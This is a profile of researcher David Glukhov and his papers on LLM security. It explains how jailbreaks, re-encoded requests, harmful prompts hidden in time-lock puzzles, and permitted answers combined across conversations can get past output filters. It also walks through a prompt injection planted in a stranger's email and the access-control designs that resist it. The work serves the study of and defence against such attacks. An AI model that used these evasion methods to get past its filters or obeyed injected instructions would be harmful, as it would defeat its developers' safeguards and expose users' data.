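# David Glukhov: career and research on the security of large language models

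## Graduate work in Toronto and the first paper

David Glukhov is a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto who works on the security of large language models (LLMs). These programs learn from large amounts of text and write replies to written requests, called prompts. Since 2023, Glukhov and several co-authors have argued that filtering a model's output cannot guarantee safety, and that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem. Glukhov's later papers are about how much information a model reveals through answers that look harmless, and how to keep private data out of prompts.

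On his undated personal page, *David Glukhov*, Glukhov says he is a first-year PhD student at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, working with Nicolas Papernot and Vardan Papyan. The university will grant the degree, since the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit for AI research, doesn't admit students or grant degrees. The institute started in 2017 with $135 million in commitments from Canadian governments and companies.

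It is less clear when the doctorate began. Papernot's homepage, *Nicolas Papernot*, lists Glukhov as a PhD student who started in Winter 2023. That is hard to reconcile with "first year" on Glukhov's page, which already describes work that first appeared in 2024. Papyan's homepage, *Vardan Papyan*, from about 2024, lists Glukhov among the graduate students without giving the degree. Perhaps Glukhov started working in Papernot's group in Winter 2023 and began the PhD later, but neither supervisor says so or mentions an earlier degree.

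The supervisors work on quite different things. Papernot leads the CleverHans Lab, which exists to advance the security and privacy of machine learning, according to the lab's *Our mission*. Its projects include methods for making a trained model forget someone's data, proving who trained a model, and testing whether an outsider can tell which records were used in training. In *Nicolas Papernot*, the funder Schmidt Sciences lists Glukhov's 2024 preprint among the outputs of Papernot's project on verifiable AI treaties.

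Papyan is a mathematician. The Vector Institute's page on him lists a doctorate from the Technion in Israel and postdoctoral work in statistics at Stanford. Many of the papers under his name in ML Anthology, a machine learning bibliography, concern what happens inside a neural network as it trains. Several are about neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's internal representations of each class to converge towards a single point late in training.

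Ilia Shumailov and Yarin Gal, both at Oxford in 2023, were also important to the early work. Shumailov took a doctorate at Cambridge under the security researcher Ross Anderson, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Vector Institute under Papernot and Kassem Fawaz before joining Gal's research group at Oxford. In December 2023, *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (Shumailov, 2023) gave general readers a summary of the first paper on filtering. Gal probably came to the paper through Shumailov, though the summary does not confirm this.

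### Publications and current interest

Glukhov's own page is no help with publications. The only entry under that heading is a 1935 physics paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, evidently left over from a website template. The real record comes from dblp's *David Glukhov*, ML Anthology's *Glukhov, David* and the entry *David Glukhov* in the author database csauthors:

- **June 2023:** Wu, Ghomi and colleagues (2023), *Augment then Smooth*. Journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024. Glukhov is third of six authors.
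- **July 2023:** *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* The same five authors published *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Glukhov is first author of both.
- **July 2024:** *A False Sense of Safety*, which became *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Glukhov is first of five authors.
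- **April 2025:** *Preempt*. Conference version at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2026. Glukhov is second of seven authors.

On his personal page, Glukhov lists a newer interest, hallucination, where a generative model produces fluent but false text. He wants to understand why, when and how this happens. His csauthors entry, which runs to 2026, includes no papers on the subject.

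### Safety training, filters and differential privacy

A language model that has only learned from text has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore add safety training, often using human ratings of the model's answers, until it tends to refuse requests for things like malware. These refusals are unreliable because some prompts, called jailbreaks, get the model to produce answers its developers meant it to refuse. Shumailov cites both experiments and theoretical arguments against relying on models to censor themselves.

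So developers add a second layer, an external filter that checks the prompt or the answer. The filter is often another language model acting as a classifier. It passes permitted text and replaces anything else, for instance with a refusal. Glukhov's papers on filtering examine whether this second layer can ever provide a guarantee.

In privacy research a guarantee of that sort already exists. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006, and the idea is to compare two worlds, one in which a dataset includes your record and one in which it doesn't. Training involves randomness, so each world has a range of models that might come out at the end. If the two ranges are nearly the same, nobody who inspects the finished model can learn much about whether you took part. In the form that Wu and colleagues use, a training procedure M is differentially private if

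Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results. The number ε limits how far one record can shift the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee failing outright. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, for example, a result that had a 10% chance without your record has at most an 11% chance with it.

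The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3, the level in *Augment then Smooth*, the factor e^ε is about 20, so in the worst case a 1% chance could become a 20% chance. This bound holds whatever the attacker tries, but it is much looser than the word "private" might suggest.

### *Augment then Smooth*

Glukhov's earliest paper is about classifying images rather than language models. He is the third author. The first two, Jiapeng Wu and Atiyeh Ashari Ghomi, worked at the company Layer 6 AI, as did the fourth, Jesse Cresswell. Franziska Boenisch, then a postdoctoral fellow in Papernot's group, is fifth, and Papernot is last. It would be wrong to treat the method as Glukhov's own. But the paper's goal, like that of his later work, is to find guarantees that hold against any attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

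One of the two guarantees is differential privacy. The other, certified robustness, concerns adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier get them wrong. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks of this kind, but a new one may still succeed. Certified robustness is stronger because it provides a radius r for a given image, and no change smaller than r will alter the classifier's answer.

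The usual way to get a certificate is randomized smoothing. Take an image, make many copies, add random noise to each, let the classifier label them all, and output the most common label. A slightly altered image produces almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so if one label wins the vote comfortably, a small alteration can't overturn it. Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019 how large an alteration the vote can withstand:

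r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the vote for the first and second labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90% to 10%, r is about 0.64. In practice one estimates the shares from a finite sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

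These radii are small. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.25 lets an attacker change one pixel by a quarter of its range, or all 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit by just under 1% each.

Smoothing works only if the classifier labels noisy images well, and the obvious way to achieve that is to train it on noisy copies of the training images. This causes problems when the training must also be private. At each step, the standard method of private training, DPSGD, computes a separate gradient for every training image. The gradient is the direction in which that image would push the model's parameters. DPSGD then clips each gradient to a maximum length C, adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to update the parameters. Because clipping limits each image's influence, the noise is enough to hide any single image's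 contribution.

If ten noisy copies of your photograph each contribute a gradient of length C, your photograph can affect the update ten times as much as the noise is set to hide. The copies also take more time and memory, since the method has to compute a gradient for each of them.

Private training can also make a model less robust. Clipping and noise slow down learning, and a limited privacy budget may force the trainer to stop early. A half-trained model's output tends to change a lot in response to small changes in the input, which an attacker can exploit.

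The solution in Wu and colleagues is pleasingly simple. For each training image, their method, DP-CERT, makes K noisy copies, computes the gradients for the original and all the copies, and averages them *before* clipping:

contribution of image i = clip(average gradient over image i and its K noisy copies)

The photograph's total contribution never exceeds C, however many copies there are, so the privacy guarantee is the same as without them. De and colleagues introduced this averaging technique in 2022 to make private models more accurate, and DP-CERT uses it to improve robustness. Smoothing the trained classifier doesn't weaken the guarantee, because differential privacy covers anything one does with a model after training, as long as one doesn't use the training data again.

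Wu and colleagues tested this on the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). All the private models had ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001. The figures below show certified accuracy with noise of strength σ = 0.25, which is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of radius 0.25 or more. Accuracy without smoothing is in brackets.

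| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no privacy | 83.6 (99.1) | 55.5 (89.3) | 9.5 (94.8) |
| Private (DPSGD) | 88.3 (98.1) | 53.2 (85.9) | 3.3 (89.7) |
| Private, with noisy copies | 95.7 (98.1) | 75.8 (84.8) | 41.8 (87.6) |

Training with noisy copies gives a large improvement over plain private training everywhere, and ordinary accuracy falls by about two percentage points at most. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the improvement grows with more noise. At σ = 1, plain private training certifies 10.4% of the MNIST digits, about what guessing among ten classes would give, while training with noisy copies certifies 85.6%. On CIFAR10, the improvement shrinks from 38.5 percentage points at σ = 0.25 to 19.5 at σ = 1. Even with the new method, fewer than half of the CIFAR10 test images get a certificate, at a radius that is not very demanding.

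The table doesn't show how much performance is lost to privacy, because the main comparison doesn't include a non-private model that was also trained on noisy copies. The CIFAR10 models started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, so their privacy guarantee covers only the images from the later stage of training.

The claim to beat earlier methods is less well supported. The best of these was TransDenoiser, which Tang and colleagues published in 2022. Wu and colleagues copied its published results rather than rerunning it, citing its complexity and the lack of a usable open-source version. The two methods also started from different pre-trained networks. The one in DP-CERT is much smaller, which makes the result more impressive, but it is also a newer design, which may account for some of the gain. The size of the gain is uncertain too. The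 abstract gives it as up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy, while the text has "over 250% better" at a radius of 0.7, which would be more than 3.5 times.

The comparisons among versions of DP-CERT are easier to trust, since Wu and colleagues ran all of them. They tried replacing the random noise with alterations designed to fool the model, and adding either of two terms to the training objective that reward stable answers. These changes made little difference. On CIFAR10 at σ = 0.25, the three elaborate versions reached 44.3%, 41.6% and 41.7%, against 41.8% for plain noise. Making more copies of each image barely helped either. They therefore recommend plain noise and few copies for a model trained from scratch, and adding one of the extra terms for a pre-trained model, because it preserves slightly more ordinary accuracy.

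They also measured how steeply the model's error rises as the pixels of each MNIST test image change, to see why private training alone leaves a model fragile. Under plain private training, the images fell into two groups, one with very steep slopes. Clipping is probably the cause, because it shrinks the large gradients that unusual images produce, so the model never properly learns images of that kind. Training with noisy copies shifted the whole distribution towards gentler slopes, and the model's output generally changed more slowly around images with larger certified radii.

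If that explanation is right, people whose data differ most from everyone else's fare worst under private training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that differential privacy can make models less fair, but did not test whether DP-CERT has the same effect.

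## The argument that filtering is a security problem, 2023 to 2024

Glukhov's work on language models began in July 2023 with the preprint *LLM Censorship*. In it, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued that no filter that judges texts by their meaning can be guaranteed to stop every forbidden answer, however good its classifier. They wanted developers to think like security engineers, who assume a capable attacker and limit what that attacker can reach, rather than like machine learning researchers, who would respond to a failing filter by training a better one. A year later, in *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) kept both of the preprint's theorems but drew a more cautious conclusion.

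### What counts as a filter

The developer first chooses P, the set of permitted texts. A censorship mechanism, or filter, is then a function f:

f(x) = x if x is in P

f(x) = x′ otherwise, where x′ is some other text in P

The replacement x′ can be a refusal such as "I am unable to answer", and P can differ for prompts and answers. The definition excludes methods that inspect a model's internal workings, which Glukhov and colleagues regard as too error-prone to support a guarantee. It also excludes filters that check the prompt and the answer together.

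How hard f is to compute depends on whether the developer defines forbidden text by its form or its meaning. Syntactic censorship uses form, for example whether a text contains a word from a list of slurs. A computer can check that exactly, but the check misses misspelled slurs. Semantic censorship uses meaning, for example whether a text explains how to commit tax fraud. Many existing filters attempt semantic censorship, and both theorems are about such filters.

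### Programs and Rice's theorem

Language models write code, and a developer may want to block code that works as malware. The first result, a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, applies here. It covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

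A perfect malware filter cannot exist, because Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Given any program Q, you could write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then, if Q stops, deletes the user's files. The new program is malware exactly when Q stops, so a perfect filter could be used to tell whether any program stops.

Turing's programs have unlimited time and memory, however, so Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out the consequences in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a list of every answer and whether to allow it. Such a list is impractical, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces it would need about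 10^470 entries to cover all answers of 100 pieces. Nor can any algorithm produce a correct filter for every length. A more useful exception arises when the developer accepts only programs that finish within a known number of steps, because the filter can then run them and see what they do.

The theorem also covers less than the 2024 version suggests in places. A summary box there describes censoring "text" by its content as undecidable, but the discussion above it limits the result to "programs". A rule about all text is undecidable because it includes programs, but the filter's mistakes could all involve programs. An essay doesn't have behaviour in Rice's sense. Amer and colleagues extend the theorem to ordinary messages only by assuming a reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they note that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

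The most important gap in the argument is that a filter can be safe without classifying every program correctly. It can pass the programs it verifies and block the rest. Rice's theorem implies only that it will then block some harmless programs. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every possible text, and no algorithm can always determine whether a text is permitted, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

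The infinitely many permitted texts that are blocked could all be ones that nobody would ever request. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter stops everything forbidden and blocks permitted answers as rarely as desired, but they also prove that no general method exists for finding it. Rice's theorem therefore establishes that safety requires some loss of usefulness, but not that the loss is large. The long struggle to detect malware in practice, which Glukhov and colleagues also cite, is better evidence of a large loss.

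### The re-encoding theorem

The second result holds for texts of any fixed maximum length, so it avoids the problem with infinity. It starts from the sensible intuition that instructions dangerous in English are just as dangerous in French to someone who reads French. Glukhov and colleagues make this a requirement of semantic censorship: if x is forbidden and g is a re-encoding that the reader can undo, then g(x) is forbidden too. They also assume that the model can apply any re-encoding the user describes. From these assumptions they prove that a filter that doesn't know the reader's encoding must permit everything or nothing.

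Four texts are enough to see why. Call them A, B, C and D, and suppose the developer forbids only D.

1. Take the re-encoding that swaps A with D and leaves B and C alone. Applying it twice gets you back where you started, so it is reversible.
2. A user who has this swap in mind asks for something to which the answer is D. The model applies the swap and outputs A.
3. The user turns A back into D. By the requirement above, A is therefore forbidden for this user.
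4. The filter receives only A, with no sign of which encoding the user has in mind, so it has to block A.
5. Swapping D with B, or D with C, rules out those texts in the same way.

If one text is forbidden, all the others must be too, so the filter f must permit either every text or none. If it permits none, it cannot output even a refusal, because it needs at least one permitted text to use as a replacement.

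The finding that a perfect filter exists whenever answers have a maximum length is compatible with Glukhov's theorem. Amer and colleagues explain that their forbidden texts form a fixed set. In Glukhov's theorem, what is forbidden depends on what each reader can decode.

The proof works, but the swap requires the user to have the forbidden text already. The user needs a rule that A stands for D, and writing down that rule means writing down D. The model adds only the confirmation that D is the answer. That can be valuable if the user had several candidates, but it is much less than teaching someone something dangerous.

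Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers typically don't know which texts the filter permits, so a real attacker would need a general encoding chosen in advance. But such an encoding would hardly ever turn a forbidden text into an ordinary permitted sentence. The result would usually look like gibberish, which a filter can refuse on form alone. Glukhov and colleagues rely on the same improbability when they defend a filter of their own design.

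A filter that reads the prompt as well as the answer might catch the user's instructions for the encoding. The 2024 version acknowledges that the strict theorem doesn't cover such filters, but argues that judging those instructions is again a problem about programs. This reply has all the same gaps as the first argument.

The third argument, which appears in both versions, is that a user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into a forbidden whole. A filter that checks one text at a time cannot detect this. The argument does not depend on infinite programs or a tailored code, and Glukhov's next paper builds on it.

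### A later result from cryptography

The main weakness of the re-encoding theorem is that the user must supply a secret. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) removes this requirement by using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even on many computers at once. In the classic version, the solver must square a number many times in a row, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to find the answer faster.

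Their main theorem is about filters on prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that the harmful prompts work on that model but can't be distinguished from the innocent ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The theorem assumes, as cryptographers widely believe, that time-lock puzzles exist and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist too.

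The assumption about speed is realistic. Ball and colleagues note that Meta's Llama Guard 4, a filtering model, has around 12 billion parameters, and that leading models are significantly larger. But the theorem proves only that *some* model defeats every fast filter, and the model in the proof has a special mode for finding and opening puzzles. Ball and colleagues consider this enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's internals would want the filter to work on every model. That is fair if the goal is a universal guarantee, but the theorem does not establish how well a fast filter can work on the models people actually use.

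Their theorem about filters on answers allows the filter to be slower than the model. But they choose the definition of harm, and checking an answer against it may take far longer than either the model or the filter can run. A third theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them and depends on watermarks that survive the rewriting.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as much computing power to safety as to capability. Their first theorem only partly supports this, because it shows that a filter using much less computing power than the model can fail, but not that one using as much would succeed.

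### Approved templates

Glukhov and colleagues also made two constructive proposals, both in appendices. The first is an extreme form of syntactic censorship. The developer writes a fairly short list of approved templates, and the filter blocks everything else. A template for summarizing an email might be "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] at [time] about [topic]". A language model can choose the template that fits best, and ordinary software can fill in the slots.

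If the model chooses the wrong template, the user still gets approved text. People can check every template in advance because the list is short. Encoding a secret is little use against this defense, since the encoded text would have to match a template by luck. The theorem about prompts in Ball and colleagues doesn't apply to such a list either, because it requires a large variety of innocent prompts.

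The templates' obvious weakness is their slots, which can carry anything if they accept free text. The 2023 version proposed checking how each template affects the program that receives it. The 2024 version adds that slots should take only permitted values, which ordinary software handles separately. Even then, permitted answers can combine into something forbidden, and checking every combination could be impractical.

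A system like this is much less useful because it refuses a huge number of safe texts. Glukhov and colleagues point out that if the developer also restricts prompts to templates and makes the model deterministic, a lookup table could replace the model.

### Access control and an email assistant

The second proposal, access control, is more practical because it does not require judging texts. It sets which users, programs and data may read, change or instruct which others. Glukhov and colleagues adapt Kenneth Biba's 1977 model for protecting the integrity of information, meaning its trustworthiness rather than its secrecy. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing LLM agents, summarizes Biba's rule as the principle that untrusted data should not influence actions that require trusted inputs.

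Every user, model, tool and file gets a level of trust, and the main rules are:

- A tool carries out instructions only from users or models at its own level or higher.
- Users and models read only files at their own level or higher.
- Users, models and tools change only files at their own level or lower.

Together these let information flow only from more trusted to less trusted levels. A model usually takes on the trust level of whoever first prompts it.

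Suppose you ask an assistant to handle your mail. You, your calendar and the tool that sends mail are trusted, but messages from strangers are not. One stranger's message contains instructions for the assistant. Because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, the assistant may follow the stranger's instructions. This is a prompt injection, and a filter would have to judge the meaning of every message to detect it.

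The rules give your assistant your level of trust, so it can't read the message. A second, untrusted model can. The message may completely deceive that model, but the model can't act on it, because the mail tool ignores its instructions and it can't change your calendar. This keeps you safe, but you also never hear about it when another stranger wants to arrange a genuine meeting.

The untrusted model picks the meeting template, and the system passes it to the user's assistant because the developer has approved it. Software checks that the date is a valid date. The topic could hide another instruction, so the software stores it where the assistant never reads it and shows it only to the user. If the user agrees, the assistant books the meeting. The stranger can still lie to the user about the meeting but can't give the assistant instructions. If the message is instead a delicate question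 about a contract, the user sees only the closest available template.

Glukhov and colleagues admit that the access rules alone are too restrictive for practical use, so they need a filter as an exception. But the approach has an advantage over filtering text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions, provided it observes every action and can stop each one. The list can include "send mail to a stranger" without anyone having to define a dangerous email. The advantage disappears if the harm lies in the text itself, because the monitor then has to judge the text before delivering it.

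### Later designs that separate instructions from data

Other researchers have since built assistants along these lines, including CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in 2025. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model plans the task, and the system puts any untrusted material it fetches into variables that the planner can pass around but not read. A second, quarantined model processes the contents. The plan can't depend on what the tools return during the task, so a stranger's message can't change it.

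CaMeL shares an author and a security outlook with Glukhov's paper, but calling it an outgrowth of that paper would overstate the connection. The programmer Simon Willison had already proposed using two models in this way in April 2023, and Glukhov and colleagues cite his proposal.

Kolluri and colleagues report that agents built on these designs complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of assistants under attack. They think the comparison is unfair because it allows the secure agents no human help while effectively giving the unprotected agents unlimited human approval. Their design, Prudentia, gives the planner the security rules and lets it ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once rather than each job separately. With OpenAI's small model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without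 human approval, compared with 50% for FIDES, the earlier design it extends.

In a second test, with simulated websites, attackers diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia. The tasks were easy to protect, though, because posting a comment or upvoting a post doesn't require an agent to read anything untrusted.

The guarantee also depends on correct labels and on trusting the user, the planner and the tools. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. So the security approach has done best at stopping strangers from taking over a user's assistant. It does little to stop users from asking the assistant for something dangerous, which is the problem the two theorems are about.

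### From the preprint to the conference paper

The 2023 preprint states bluntly that filtering "should not be viewed as an ML problem" and that developers should treat it as a security problem instead. The 2024 version still criticizes the machine learning approach, but it mainly calls for new definitions and methods, and describes its own proposals as "an initial attempt". It also limits the demand for guarantees to high-stakes cases, such as those involving information that could threaten national security.

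Some claims became milder, but the 2024 version also adds a summary box that stretches Rice's theorem to all text and a statement that current approaches are "fundamentally flawed".

In their discussion of limitations, Glukhov and colleagues concede that they studied worst cases, that attackers may not reliably find the texts a filter can't judge, and that insisting on verification may therefore be too conservative. They maintain that re-encoding and combining permitted pieces are more serious, because attackers could use both reliably. But they are no longer sure that people working on AI safety want guarantees, and think the field may settle for empirical evidence that a system is safe. They suggest that their results would still be useful in that case for designing attacks to test a system and for informing policy.

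## Measuring what permitted answers reveal, 2024 to 2025

Glukhov's next paper, *A False Sense of Safety* (2024), is about users who combine permitted answers into something forbidden. He and his colleagues argued that a model could resist every jailbreak and still reveal information its developers meant to withhold. Ziwen Han, also at Toronto and the Vector Institute, was a new co-author, and Gal was no longer an author. The October 2024 revision was titled *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*.

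For example, suppose a company's AI assistant must never reveal what Maria earns but may give out salary totals, which managers need for their budgets. Someone asks for the total for Maria's team of five and gets $400,000. In a new conversation, the same person asks for the total for the four team members in Toronto and gets $300,000. The fifth member, Maria, works in Montreal, so she earns $100,000. The assistant followed its rules both times, and a filter that checks each answer for Maria's salary would have blocked neither.

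### Two kinds of attacker

In the paper's terms, a security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output, as in jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacker scores 1 if the answer belongs to the forbidden set and 0 otherwise, and the model is secure if no prompt lets the attacker score 1. The definition assumes that both the attacker and the developer know the forbidden set and can check whether an answer is in it.

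An inferential adversary, like the person asking about Maria's team, wants to learn something forbidden and doesn't care whether any single answer contains it. How far the attack succeeds depends on how much more confident the attacker is after all the answers, and therefore on what the attacker believed beforehand.

Maria's assistant never produces a forbidden output, but it still gives her salary away. A jailbreak can also succeed without teaching the attacker anything, perhaps because the model made up its answer or the attacker already knew it. Developers usually test a model by counting how often jailbreak prompts get a forbidden output. This count misses leaks like Maria's and overstates the danger of jailbreaks that teach the attacker nothing. The published version, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025), proposes measuring what the attacker learns instead.

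Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed by experiment in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own. Glukhov and colleagues call this the closest work to theirs, and say they add a formal theory and a way to measure the risk.

### The leakage measure

The measure compares the attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion before the conversation (the prior) with the confidence afterwards (the posterior). One could simply check whether the attacker's best guess changed from wrong to right, but that ignores smaller changes in confidence. Information theory has a standard alternative:

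log(posterior / prior)

This is zero if the attacker's confidence stays the same and positive if it rises. It depends only on the ratio, however. An attacker who goes from 10% to 90% confidence gets the same score as one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, although the first has practically found the answer and the second still has almost no idea. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply by the posterior:

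leakage = posterior × log(posterior / prior)

They call this impermissible information leakage. With natural logarithms, it works out as follows:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Log of the ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.17 |

The fourth score is low because the attacker was already nearly certain. A low score seems right here, since the model added little. The last score is negative because the answers misled the attacker.

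If there are several forbidden conclusions, the measure adds up their scores. Mutual information, the usual information-theoretic quantity, would count permitted conclusions too. Glukhov and colleagues leave those out because a developer has no reason to mind if an attacker becomes sure of something permitted. But permitted conclusions can be false. If only Maria's real salary is forbidden, an assistant that wrongly convinced everyone she earns $60,000 would, oddly, do very well on this measure.

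In their experiment, collecting permitted answers revealed more than a common automated jailbreaking method did. In the 2024 preprint, the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. The published experiment is larger but has no significance tests. It also includes only one jailbreaking method, so it can't show that permitted answers reveal more than the best jailbreaks would.

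### Limiting the total

A developer who wants a guarantee needs a limit on leakage, and Glukhov and colleagues call theirs information censorship. The developer chooses a bound ε, a number of questions k, and a set of beliefs that attackers might start with. The guarantee holds if the expected leakage is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every starting belief in the set. The limit applies to expected leakage because the model's answers can vary between attempts.

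Checking this directly is hopeless. Even if there were only 1,000 possible questions, there would be more than a quadrillion ways to choose six of them. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start with a filter that limits the leakage from any single question to ε, and prove that

leakage over k questions ≤ k × ε + dependence

The last term measures how much you can learn about one answer from the others once you know the secret. If it is zero, the total leakage is at most the sum of the leakage from each question, so ten questions with a limit of 0.02 each can leak no more than 0.2. Glukhov and colleagues suggest the term could be zero when there is a single true value and every answer follows from it.

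The salary example doesn't meet this condition. If you know what Maria earns, you can still work out the whole team's total from the Toronto staff's total, so the dependence term is large. Suppose a colleague initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Maria earns $100,000, and either total alone would raise that to 14%. Each answer then leaks about 0.05, and adding them gives 0.1. But a colleague who sees both totals becomes certain, which is a leakage of 2.3.

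This limitation is serious because adding up the leakage is least reliable for answers that reveal little separately but a lot together, which are the paper's main subject. The theorem is still correct because it includes the extra term, but a developer would have to estimate that term by studying combinations of questions, which the single-question limit was meant to avoid.

### Answering at random

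To show that a filter can meet the single-question limit, Glukhov and colleagues borrow from survey research. In a randomized response survey, a random device such as a coin helps decide what each person reports, so that no single answer to an embarrassing question proves anything. Their version gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise a safe reply, such as a blank. They set

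t = min(ε / worst-case leakage, 1)

where the worst case is the most that any single question could leak without the defense. If that is 0.8 and the developer wants a limit of 0.2, t is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The model gives its real answer a quarter of the time, and the average leakage is at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If a blank is worth nothing to an ordinary user, that user keeps a quarter of the model's usefulness.

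Users get far fewer real answers as the number of questions grows. To limit total leakage to 0.2 over ten questions, the developer can allow only 0.02 per question, even if leakage only adds up across questions. Then t falls to 0.025, which means users get a real answer one time in forty.

The protection is also weaker than in a survey, where nobody can tell whether a particular response is truthful. Here the attacker can see whether the model has answered. One time in four, the attacker gets the whole answer, with the full leakage of 0.8. The guarantee limits only the average leakage, so it may offer little protection if a single real answer could do great damage.

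An attacker can also succeed by repeating a question. With t at 0.25, asking ten times gives a 94% chance of at least one real answer. The theorem still holds, since it allows a total leakage of 2 over ten questions, but its limit is no longer useful. A developer would have to restrict how many questions each person can ask, even across several accounts.

Maria's assistant has the opposite problem. Suppose it refuses direct questions about her pay, so that no single question leaks more than 0.05. If the limit is 0.2, the formula sets t to 1, so the assistant always gives its real answer. Two questions are then enough to find out her salary.

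The method was part of the main argument in the 2024 preprint, but the published version moves it to an appendix. That seems right, because the method proves that a filter can satisfy the single-question definition, but few people would use a model that ignored most of their questions. Applying the method only to risky questions would spare most users, but the developer would then need a filter that recognizes risky questions, and combinations of harmless-looking questions would get past that filter.

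### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general result, which covers every filter that meets the single-question limit. It assumes that an honest user wants information too, and measures the model's usefulness by how much the user learns about a question of their own. The theorem puts a ceiling on this, made up of the leakage limit and two other amounts:

- how much of the honest user's question would still be open to someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one;
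- how much the reply teaches about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

The ceiling has to hold for every forbidden question and every attacker the developer is worried about, so the lowest ceiling applies. It barely affects a baker asking why bread rises, because knowing a forbidden fact about, say, a dangerous disease would do almost nothing to answer that question. But a doctor trying to treat that disease may need much the same knowledge as the attacker. In that case, the forbidden fact would answer nearly all of the doctor's question, so a strict limit on what the attacker can learn restricts the doctor just as strictly.

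The theorem is weaker than the claim in their abstract that defenses of this kind "inevitably incur safety-utility trade-offs". A ceiling does not reduce what a user learns if it is higher than anything the user could have learned anyway, and the proof does not establish how often it is lower. The measure also leaves out everything people want from a language model other than information. For example, someone who asks for a politer version of an email may be delighted with it without learning anything.

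The paper's appendix has a more concrete example of the trade-off. Glukhov and colleagues tried unlearning, a kind of extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Its score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, fell from 66% to 37.5%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 82.4% to 76%. The unlearning used only material on biology and computer security, yet the model's score on the chemistry questions dropped too, from 63.7% to 53.7%.

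This result supports the idea that useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate, but it probably overstates how much useful knowledge is lost through unlearning. Glukhov and colleagues lacked the computing power to search for the best settings, so they reused ones from a different model. They still consider unlearning a promising route to information censorship, provided someone can attach a guarantee to it.

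### The comparison with data privacy

The idea of limiting leakage comes from data privacy. Organizations publishing data about people used to remove names and other identifying details, or make each record look the same as several others. But researchers found that they could often identify people anyway by combining several datasets or using background knowledge. This worked because a combination of details could fit only one person, even if each detail might fit thousands. Differential privacy was developed in response to these findings.

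Glukhov and colleagues think AI safety is still where data privacy was when people protected datasets by removing names. Blocking forbidden answers, like removing names, doesn't account for what people can work out from the rest. They hope their theory will lead to a "paradigm shift" like the one in data privacy.

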